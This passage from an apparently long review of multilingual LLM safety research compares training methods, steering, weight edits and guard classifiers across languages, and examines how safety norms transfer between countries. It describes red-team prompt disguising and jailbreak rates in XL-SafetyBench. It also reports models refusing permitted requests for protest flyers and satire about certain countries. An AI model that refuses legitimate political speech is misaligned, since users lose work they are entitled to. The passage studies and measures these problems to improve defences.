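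Qwen3 8B improved less, from 21.7% to about 10%. Its Swahili rate was still 63.8% in the better of two versions of the method, but 57.1 percentage points of that were incoherent answers and 6.7 were harmful ones. The model had reasoned safely in English but then failed to write usable Swahili, and self-distillation can't teach a model a language it never learned.

The results depend heavily on what the teacher is shown. When the researchers gave it a ready-made refusal instead of the English question and instruction, Llama's harmful-response rate fell only to 11.6% and its knowledge score dropped to 18.6%. They suspect that the model learned to copy refusals without connecting them to harm. For Qwen's teacher, Chinese worked almost as well as English.

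Qin and colleagues give the cost of answers as zero, which is fair but leaves out the cost of translating the questions. The method also requires a model that behaves well in English, so it would do less for models such as Grok. The student won't learn to refuse anything the English-language teacher doesn't treat as harmful. The main results include no measure of over-refusal, and both test sets were translated.

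Learning refusals from a different model is riskier. Lemofouet and colleagues describe training open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. This raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 points because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous ones made the increase smaller.

### English requests with answers in other languages

Zhang, Guo and colleagues also start from a model's English behaviour, but use a few fixed refusals. They first tested whether the language of the request or the language of the answer matters more. For Llama 3 8B on MultiJail's low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), the harmful-response rate was 18.8% when both were in the low-resource language, 13.0% when the request was in English instead, and 2.9% when the answer was in English instead. Understanding the request therefore seems to be the smaller part of the problem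 in these languages. These rates cover only cases where the model answered in the language it was told to use.

Based on this result, the researchers built training data from 50 harmful English requests. They put an instruction such as "Please answer in Swahili" in front of each request and paired it with a standard refusal in the requested language. Doing this for ten languages produced 500 examples without translating the requests.

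| Training of Llama 3 8B | Harmful-response rate on MultiJail | In the three low-resource languages | Knowledge questions, English | Knowledge questions, five other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 25.1% | 61.0% | 47.0% |
| Translated requests and refusals | 1.05% | 2.0% | 56.0% | 25.2% |
| English requests, refusals in the target language | 0.2% | 0.1% | 61.0% | 44.2% |

The test requests were in the target languages, so refusals learned from English requests carried over to requests in Swahili. Zhang, Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller loss of ability to smaller changes in the model's weights. They measured these changes for single training steps on ten requests, which suggests the explanation but doesn't confirm it. For the DeepSeek model, the advantage over translated data was small. It scored 30.6% on the knowledge questions, compared with 30.0% for translated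 data.

The English knowledge test had only 100 questions, so the difference between 61% and 56% is five questions. Every training example was a refusal. A knowledge test would show whether the model had started refusing exam questions, but not whether it had started refusing harmless requests, such as one about kitchen knives. The researchers acknowledge that ideas of safety differ between cultures and leave those differences to future work.

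### Changing internal states or a few weights

Some methods, such as steering, require no training. Steering adds a fixed quantity to the model's internal state while it processes a request, usually along the refusal direction. In the earlier example, where harmful Swahili requests score 4, harmless ones score 0 and refusals begin above 5, adding 2 makes the model refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, as they nearly do in Bashkir, a shift large enough to make the model refuse the harmful requests will also make it refuse some harmless ones.

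The gains may not appear in practice. When Qin and colleagues tried a method based on the refusal direction, the harmful-response rate on MultiJail rose from 21.2% to 22.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 21.7% to 23.5% for Qwen3 8B. They argue that such methods often generalise poorly to new test sets.

Editing a model's weights is more promising, judging by the accounts in Lemofouet and colleagues' review. One method, Soteria, finds the attention heads (components that decide which earlier tokens to draw on) most responsible for harmful output in each language and steers only those. It sharply reduced violations while preserving language quality. Another, sparse weight editing, is based on the finding that a small subset of weights is responsible for most of the safety behaviour. It calculates a single adjustment that shifts the model's representations of harmful requests in low-resource languages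 to the region where it already handles such requests safely. In eight languages and two model families, this lowered harmful-response rates with a negligible effect on reasoning.

A third approach copies whole layers from a safety-trained model into a model that is better at a low-resource language. This improved results on MultiJail and preserved scores on general tests. All three approaches need a model that is already safe in some language. Like self-distillation, they extend that safety to other languages but don't add local knowledge.

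### Examples written by native speakers

Native speakers can supply the knowledge that the other methods lack. In the Aya experiments, training on variations of native speakers' prompts more than halved harmful answers to prompts about local harms.

Much of the other evidence comes from guard classifiers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a small classifier for Singapore trained on local categories of harm and on text in Singlish, which mixes English with other local languages. It beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and adding naively translated training data made it worse. CultureGuard was trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages. Language models generated each example for a particular culture, a classifier filtered the examples and native speakers checked the result. CultureGuard did better on non-English tests than guards trained on translated English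 data, and it worked in languages outside the training set.

The main burden is labour. The organisers of the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark kept only about one submission in ten. Training methods that need less from each contributor can help. For Singlish, where good pairs of answers are hard to collect, researchers in the review combined supervised fine-tuning with a method that needs only individual answers marked as good or bad. The combination reduced toxic output by 99%.

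Improving a model's command of a language can weaken its safety. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning safety-trained models on new languages made them less safe, even though all the data were harmless. A team that adapts a model to Hausa, for example, therefore needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards in both Hausa and English.

### Guard classifiers as an outer layer

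A guard classifier leaves the chat model unchanged, so it cannot harm the model's fluency or mathematical ability. But it can still block harmless requests, and it also works less well in some languages than in others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* lists reported coverage of 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, but both guards depend substantially on machine-translated English data. Independent evaluations have been less encouraging, and one found existing guards ineffective at detecting multilingual toxicity.

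*IndicGuard* (2026) reports per-language accuracy for guard models trained separately in English and ten South Asian languages on general, culturally adapted and jailbreak examples. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of two general-purpose guard models with human verdicts on answers to 50 harmful requests per language.

| Language | IndicGuard, requests | IndicGuard, answers | Qwen Guard, answers | Gemma Guard, answers |
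|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.4% | 84.9% | | |
| Marathi | 85.1% | 82.1% | | |
| Bengali | 84.6% | 84.1% | 86% | 80% |
| Gujarati | 84.6% | 81.2% | | |
| Telugu | 84.5% | 82.8% | 86% | 76% |
| Malayalam | 84.2% | 82.9% | | |
| Hindi | 84.2% | 84.1% | | |
| Punjabi | 84.2% | 82.4% | | |
| Kannada | 84.1% | 82.1% | | |
| Urdu | 83.7% | 83.2% | | |
| Tamil | 83.6% | 82.7% | | |
| Korean | | | 100% | 88% |
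| Swahili | | | 70% | 64% |

The IndicGuard columns aren't comparable with the other two because the tests differ. In all ten languages, IndicGuard scores within three points of its English result on requests and within four on answers, so training in each language seems to close most of the gap. The general-purpose guards do far worse in Swahili than in Korean. Qwen Guard's 70% in Swahili is based on 50 answers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, but even 81% is well below its Korean result. Human annotators judged Korean translations of the answers, so some of the apparent errors in Swahili may be translation errors.

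A guard with 84% accuracy can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 Hindi requests are harmful and the guard has the same error rate on harmful and harmless requests. It will catch about 8 of the 10 harmful requests and block about 158 of the 990 harmless ones. A developer could raise the guard's threshold for blocking, but the guard would then miss more harmful requests.

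Guards can also wrongly flag harmless requests in some languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a guard's harm score. A guard could learn this if most of the Thai or Arabic text in its training data were harmful. HaloGuard's developers designed their translated training data to remove the shortcut, and they measure over-refusal and missed harm separately in each language. A single accuracy figure would not show that a guard blocks too much in Thai and too little in Swedish.

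### Translating a request before screening it

A developer can translate each request into English and screen the translation instead of training a guard for every language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of toxicity detection in which translating first beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. The PLACES results also support this approach, since both filters missed many mixed-language prompts that they flagged in English.

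The choice between translating requests for an English guard and screening them directly depends on how many harmful requests each method catches. If translation preserves the harm in 90% of harmful requests, and the English guard catches 90% of those but misses every request whose harm was lost, the combination catches 81%. That is better than a direct guard that catches 70% of harmful Swahili requests, but worse than one that catches 85% of harmful Bengali ones. Translation therefore tends to work better in languages where guards are weak but translation is decent. It won't help in Igala if the available translation is poor, and it may erase an insult that exists only in the original language. It also adds delay to every request and sends the user's text through another system.

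Translating first is therefore the better default for toxicity in many low-resource languages. It is less clear whether this holds for calmly worded requests for dangerous help, because a slight mistranslation can remove the harmful meaning without anyone noticing.

### The methods side by side

The gains in the table below cannot be ranked. Qin and colleagues and Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested the same untrained Llama 3 8B on the same MultiJail requests but reported starting rates of 21.2% and 10.9%. Qin and colleagues counted incoherent answers as failures, while Zhang, Guo and colleagues had ChatGPT translate the answers into English and a Llama Guard model grade them. A grading difference that nearly doubles the starting rate could easily reverse the order of two good methods.

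| Method | Data needed | Languages tested | Harmful-response rate, before → after, unless stated | Tested on prompts written by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated English data (Zhang, Guo and colleagues) | 500 translated requests with refusals | 10 | 10.9% → 1.05% (Llama 3 8B) | No |
| Filled templates (Neuwinger and colleagues) | 2,000 English prompts, expanded by models to about 1.5 million | 60 | 15.9% → 2.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) | No, though native or fluent speakers rated a sample |
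| Self-distillation (Qin and colleagues) | Translated questions in 4 languages, no answers | 10 | 21.2% → 2.0% (Llama 3 8B) | No |
| English requests, refusals in other languages (Zhang, Guo and colleagues) | 50 English requests and a standard refusal per language | 10 | 10.9% → 0.2% (Llama 3 8B) | No |
| Steering by the refusal direction (Qin and colleagues) | Almost none | 10 | 21.2% → 22.4% (Llama 3 8B) | No |
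| Native speakers' prompts (Aakanksha and colleagues) | 100 human-written prompts per language, with variations written by a model | 6 | About 26% → 8–11% on local harms (Aya 23 8B) | Yes |
| Regional guard SEALGuard (Lemofouet and colleagues) | Locally sourced and translated prompts, 266,000 in the full benchmark | 9 | Defence success 48% higher than Llama Guard's | Partly |

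## Whether one country's safety methods and data protect another country's models

Developers already borrow safety work from abroad. The American Olmo team, for example, used answers from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models in its preference tuning. Breeze Guard, a Taiwanese guard classifier, is built on Meta's Llama 3 and trained mostly on examples written by a Google model. How well such borrowing protects users depends on whether developers take over a recipe (the sequence of training steps), a set of prompts and answers, or a definition of harm, usually a harm taxonomy. A team in Hanoi can apply an American recipe to Vietnamese examples without adopting any American opinions about what is dangerous. If it translates an English dataset instead, it takes over the prompts, the answers and the taxonomy together.

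### One recipe on models from different countries

Safety training methods seem to transfer fairly well between countries' models. Neuwinger and colleagues' training lowered the harmful-response rate of both Swiss and American models, and Qin and colleagues' self-distillation did the same for Llama and, less strongly, for Qwen.

The side effects were less predictable. Training on translated refusals badly damaged Llama 3 8B's general knowledge but hardly affected a DeepSeek model's. A team that adopts another team's training method therefore has to measure over-refusal and general ability again on its own model.

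A training recipe designed around English does not always need English. Qwen learned almost as well from its own Chinese behaviour in self-distillation, and RefusEU training also worked without English data. But these models could already handle English, so the experiments don't show how such recipes would work on a model that knows little English.

### Chinese models in Chinese and English

Chinese models do not always refuse most reliably in Chinese, which suggests that safety training does not protect people mainly in the developer's own language. In the tests described earlier, Qwen2.5 7B refused less reliably in Chinese than in English, while DeepSeek's models were less safe in English. Both tests used requests translated from English, so neither covered harms specific to China.

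XSafety tested the reverse case, an American model on prompts that came mostly from a Chinese benchmark. ChatGPT answered more than nine in ten of them safely in both Chinese and English. American safety training therefore covered most of what the Chinese researchers considered harmful. That is not surprising for subjects such as crime and privacy, where the two countries' ideas of harm largely overlap.

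### Ten countries in one test

Translated tests leave out harms that exist in only one country. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to include them in *XL-SafetyBench*, which has 5,500 test cases for ten country-language pairs. Each country has 450 prompts that seek harmful help and 100 scenarios that test cultural awareness. The harmful prompts cover 50 categories, half shared by all countries and half specific to one. A South Korean category, for example, is fraud involving *jeonse*, a lump-sum housing deposit. Language models with web search proposed the categories, and two native speakers per country made the final selection.

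The researchers then had a language model disguise each harmful request until a test model answered it, and repeated this with three test models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the prompts that worked to ten leading international models. The table shows the harmful-response rates and cultural awareness, which is explained below.

| Country (language) | GPT-5.4, harmful | Qwen3.5-397B, harmful | Ten models, harmful | Ten models, cultural awareness | Best national model, cultural awareness |
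|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 40.4% | 7.1% | 34.5% | 69.5% | None tested |
| Indonesia (Indonesian) | 42.0% | 10.4% | 38.7% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| Türkiye (Turkish) | 33.8% | 9.3% | 39.1% | 38.5% | 1.8% |
| India (Hindi) | 48.7% | 13.8% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 7.0% |
| France (French) | 52.9% | 16.7% | 43.6% | 46.1% | 0.0% |
| Germany (German) | 36.2% | 14.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% | 2.0% |
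| Japan (Japanese) | 58.0% | 19.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% | 13.1% |
| Spain (Spanish) | 50.2% | 19.6% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 2.0% |
| South Korea (Korean) | 45.3% | 29.1% | 52.8% | 59.8% | 30.0% |
| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 63.8% | 40.4% | 57.0% | 44.1% | 14.4% |

The models were safest on average on the American prompts and least safe on the Emirati ones, but individual models varied. GPT-5.4 was safer on the Turkish and German prompts than on the American ones. Qwen3.5, although Chinese, was safest on the American prompts, and its rate of unsafe responses was four times as high on the South Korean ones. The benchmark has no Chinese set, so it doesn't measure Qwen3.5's safety in its developers' own language.

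Grok 4.20's rate was 3.1% for the United States and 48.2% for Spain, but on MultiJail, English was the least safe language for xAI's models. The two tests used different model versions, and MultiJail used plain requests while the prompts here were disguised. A model's safest language can therefore depend on the kind of request.

Because the prompts had already worked on at least one model, all the rates of harmful answers are much higher than they would be for ordinary requests. OpenAI's and Google's models may also look worse than they should, since the three models used to select the prompts were theirs. Their average rates were 43% to 59%, compared with 3% and 6% for two Claude models. But selection can't fully explain the differences between models, because Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 gave harmful answers to more than 90% of the prompts.

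The selection may also distort comparisons between countries. In a language where the three test models refused well, only well-disguised prompts would have been selected, so that country's prompts would be harder to resist. The Emirati prompts may be more dangerous for this reason, or the models' refusals may be weaker in Arabic.

The ten models gave harmful answers about as often in the country-specific categories (45.3% of prompts) as in the shared ones (44.2%). This suggests that a general tendency to refuse extends to many harms that the developers never listed. But prompts in the shared categories also mentioned local banks and apps, and every prompt had passed the same filter, so the test probably understates the difference.

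### Knowing a custom and noticing it

In each cultural scenario, a user asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions a detail that would cause offence or break a law, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, as a thank-you present. The cultural awareness score is the share of relevant answers in which the model points out the problem, which refusal training does not teach it to do.

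The ten models averaged 49.9%, compared with 83.2% when Choi and colleagues asked about the same customs directly. Grok 4.20 scored 83.9% on the direct questions but only 25.4% otherwise, while GPT-5.4 fell less, from 84.9% to 64.4%. The direct questions were also shorter, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the models can correctly answer questions about many foreign customs and often don't apply that information unless the user brings the custom up.

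The language of the scenario made little difference, and the average across seven countries was 47.5% in both English and the local language. English worked slightly better for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and the local language slightly better for Spain, France and Germany. The researchers suggest this is because much of the writing that explains non-European customs is in English, but they treat this explanation as tentative because the differences are at most about six points.

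Good refusals and cultural awareness did not always occur together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest harmful-response rate (2.8%) and an awareness score of 68.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest awareness score (76.1%) and a harmful-response rate of 43.4%. Across the seven closed-weight models, the correlation between the two measures was weak and could be due to chance. A developer that borrows an effective method for training refusals may therefore not gain cultural awareness from it.

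### Models built for one country

Local developers might do better, since they choose their training text with one country in mind. For every country except the United States, Choi and colleagues tested this by giving the country's cases to three models built for its main language, for a total of 27 national models.

In every country, the best national model scored well below the international average for cultural awareness (last column of the table). Eight of the 27 national models, including all three French ones, never pointed out a problem. Mistral Large 3, an international model from a French company, scored 11.0% in France and 32.0% in the United States.

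Size partly explains the national models' low scores. The average score was 1.1% for national models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 13.8% for those with more than 50 billion. But A.X-K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters, scored 7.0%, compared with an average of 59.8% for the international models in that country. The national models may also have knowledge that the test didn't reveal, because the researchers put the direct questions only to the international models.

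The national models gave harmful answers to about 62% of the prompts, compared with 46% for the international models in the same nine countries. Some national models had low harmful-response rates because many of their answers were irrelevant or garbled. Across the 27 models, the harmful-response rate and the incoherent-answer rate had a correlation of −0.81. The table lists the seven national models with harmful-response rates below 35%, and the South Korean model EXAONE for comparison.

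| Model | Country | Harmful | Incoherent or irrelevant | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| Iberian-7B | Spain | 32.9% | 27.1% | 40.0% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
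| EXAONE-236B | South Korea | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

CroissantLLM gave almost as few harmful answers as the Claude models, but it refused fewer than a third of the prompts. Sarvam-105B gave four times as many harmful answers as CroissantLLM, yet it is the better-protected model because it understood the prompts and refused nearly two-thirds of them.

The correlation of −0.81 somewhat overstates the pattern. No reply can be both harmful and incoherent, so a model that gives more replies of one kind has fewer left for the other, and some negative correlation would appear anyway. The researchers acknowledge this.

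These results don't show that local data are useless, because the national models also differ from the international ones in size, budget and probably the amount of safety training. Two of the Indonesian models, for example, are versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 with extra training on Indonesian text. They pointed out 4% and 3% of the cultural problems, but without scores for the original Gemma 2 and Llama 3, nobody can tell whether the extra training helped.

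### Taiwan and the limits of a shared language

A developer in Taiwan could in principle use safety data from mainland China, since Mandarin is the main language in both. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), of MediaTek Research and National Taiwan University, wrote their own instead. Their *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* presents a test, TS-Bench, and a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters. TS-Bench has 200 harmful prompts in six categories and 200 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a genuine delivery notice to match a fake one.

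The researchers trained Breeze Guard on about 12,000 prompts. Human experts wrote the first examples, Gemini 3 Pro produced variations on them, and annotators reviewed a large part of the result. They compared the finished guard with IBM's Granite Guardian, a general-purpose guard of the same size, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags. A perfect guard has an F1 of 1. If a guard raised no false alarms (P = 1), an F1 of 0.18 would mean it caught about one harmful prompt in ten.

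| Category | Granite Guardian | Breeze Guard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.85 | +0.67 |
| Illegal financial advice | 0.38 | 0.80 | +0.42 |
| Medical misinformation | 0.80 | 0.87 | +0.07 |
| Gender discrimination | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Hatred of ethnic and social groups | 0.86 | 0.98 | +0.12 |
| Political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| All prompts | 0.69 | 0.86 | +0.17 |

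(Breeze Guard can also write out its reasoning first. This raises its score on scams to 0.93 and lowers the overall score to 0.84.)

Local training mattered most for harms that look like everyday messages. In one common fraud, scammers tell people to cancel a mistaken instalment plan at a cash machine. To catch it, a guard must have learned that no cash machine in Taiwan can do this. Hostile language was much easier for the foreign guard. Granite Guardian made no mistakes on political manipulation, although Hsu and colleagues had expected foreign models to have trouble recognising the local nicknames for party supporters.

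Culture may not be the only reason for the large differences. Breeze Guard was trained on the same six categories that the test uses. Granite Guardian's developers had their own list of harms, which may not count scam messages as harmful prompts. If so, Granite Guardian lacked a definition of this harm more than knowledge of Taiwan, and adding the category might fix much of the problem.

Hsu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that safety fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the boundary between safe and unsafe content, and that knowledge of the culture has to come from pretraining. They therefore began with Breeze 2, a version of Llama 3 that had continued pretraining on Traditional Chinese text. As evidence, they asked Breeze 2 and IBM's general Granite model about two insults, one of them based on a stereotype about the Hakka minority, and only Breeze 2 recognised them. Two examples are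 weak evidence, and IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, scored 0.86 on hatred of social groups, so it seems to recognise many insults that the general model might miss. Hsu and colleagues did not fine-tune any other base model on their data, which would have tested the idea directly.

Hsu and colleagues did not test a mainland Chinese model, so no direct comparison supports the claim that a shared language is not enough for safety training to transfer. The claim is still plausible, because a mainland dataset is unlikely to include fake messages from Taiwan's health insurance agency. Definitions of harm also differ. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, whereas Hsu and colleagues count political debate, satire and criticism of policy as harmless.

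The specialised guard gained local knowledge but got worse at screening English prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of real English prompts to a chatbot, Breeze Guard scored 0.49 with written-out reasoning and Granite Guardian 0.65. Hsu and colleagues describe the loss on English tests as slight, but this loss of 0.16 is about as large as the guard's overall gain on Taiwanese prompts in the same mode (0.15). A company serving both Taiwanese and English-speaking users would need two guards, or one guard trained on both kinds of data.

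### State-controlled text in the pretraining data

Pretraining can also give a model norms that its developer didn't choose. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state into CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with such articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would remove little of the material.

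To test how such text affects a model, the researchers gave extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little Chinese. They trained one version on articles scripted by the government, another on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave each version the same English-language training that normally turns a base model into an assistant.

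After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had smaller effects in the same direction. Answers to prompts in Traditional Chinese and Japanese also became more favourable, as did answers in English to some extent.

English-language training after pretraining did not remove a bias that the model had acquired from Chinese text. But that training wasn't designed to remove it, and favourable opinions about a government differ from dangerous instructions. The researchers also added the articles in one block at the end of pretraining, whereas commercial developers mix such text with the rest of their pretraining data.

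Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, after translation into one language, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. With an LLM as the judge, the larger models showed a stronger effect (88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet). These were older models, but the researchers say they have repeated this test and two others on newer ones. In an example from the Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition.

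Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with a less free press, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the researchers found no sign that any government had set out to influence the models.

DeepSeek does not fit the pattern. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested statements about Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's bias towards Beijing's position was 40 points greater in English than in Chinese. If the bias came only from Chinese pretraining text, it should be at least as strong in Chinese. The paper speculates that the company may have tuned the English answers for foreign audiences. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a company's home region affects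 its training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

### Foreign speech laws in English answers

Restrictive norms can also appear in refusals, even when the whole conversation is in English. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the Board sent English prompts to ten models from an Australian internet address and collected 13,524 answers. The prompts concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

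The models refused to write a protest flyer or a satirical poem in 34% of cases for the first group and 14% for the second. They refused requests for an opinion equally often for both groups (41%) and nearly always refused requests involving violence.

Two American models had larger gaps than the Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate was 4% for the freer places and 30% for the others, and DeepSeek-V3's was 7% and 35%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 0% to 30%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 16% to 59%. But GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused. Since developers in the same country produced such different models, training on the world's text does not make the gap unavoidable.

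Taiwan fits the Board's explanation poorly. Its laws protect political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four free places. The Board's table on Taiwan also lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, which never refused according to the text. The table would match the text if its Google and DeepSeek rows were swapped, in which case DeepSeek-V3 probably refused a quarter of these requests.

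The Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause, which could be the training text, the safety training, deliberate restrictions or a combination. The models may have learned to protect people from danger and therefore refused requests about countries where protesting is dangerous. Some refusals mentioned the risk to participants, and most models refused to write flyers more often than poems. But models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and some refusals cited rules against criticising any world leader, although the same models criticised Donald Trump and King Charles III.

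Choi and colleagues' cultural scenarios give a model credit for warning users about laws against insulting a monarch, and a traveller to Thailand would want that warning. But if a model refuses to write a flyer for someone in Australia because of such a law, it is applying a law that does not bind that person.

### Separating the recipe, the data and the country

The evidence that safety training methods transfer between countries is stronger than the evidence that data and norms do not. Researchers have applied the same training steps to American, Swiss and Chinese models and measured the change, whereas most of the evidence about data comes from comparing models that differ in many ways at once. Granite Guardian and Breeze Guard, for example, differ in base model, training prompts and taxonomy.

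Some safety data from one country can help protect another country's models. The Aya prompts, for example, made a Canadian company's model safer. The clearest failures involve messages whose harm depends on local facts, such as the Taiwanese scams. Models may also apply one country's definitions of harm too readily in another, if the refusals that the Oversight Board recorded result from other countries' speech laws.

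None of these studies varied the country of the pretraining text and the country of the safety data independently. A study that did so would need two base models of similar size, one pretrained mostly on English and the other mostly on Chinese. Researchers would train two copies of each model with the same safety method, one on examples written by Americans and one on examples written in China, with each set translated for the other model. Native speakers would then grade all four versions in both languages, on harms common to both countries and on harms specific to each. If the source of the examples mattered only for the country-specific harms, developers could share most of their data and write only the local examples themselves.

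Hsu and colleagues could easily test part of this in Taiwan by fine-tuning Granite Guardian on their 12,000 prompts and running TS-Bench again. If Granite Guardian caught up with Breeze Guard on scams, the local prompts would be enough, and a country without its own pretrained model could still build a good guard. If it didn't, that would be the first direct support for their view that the knowledge has to come from pretraining.
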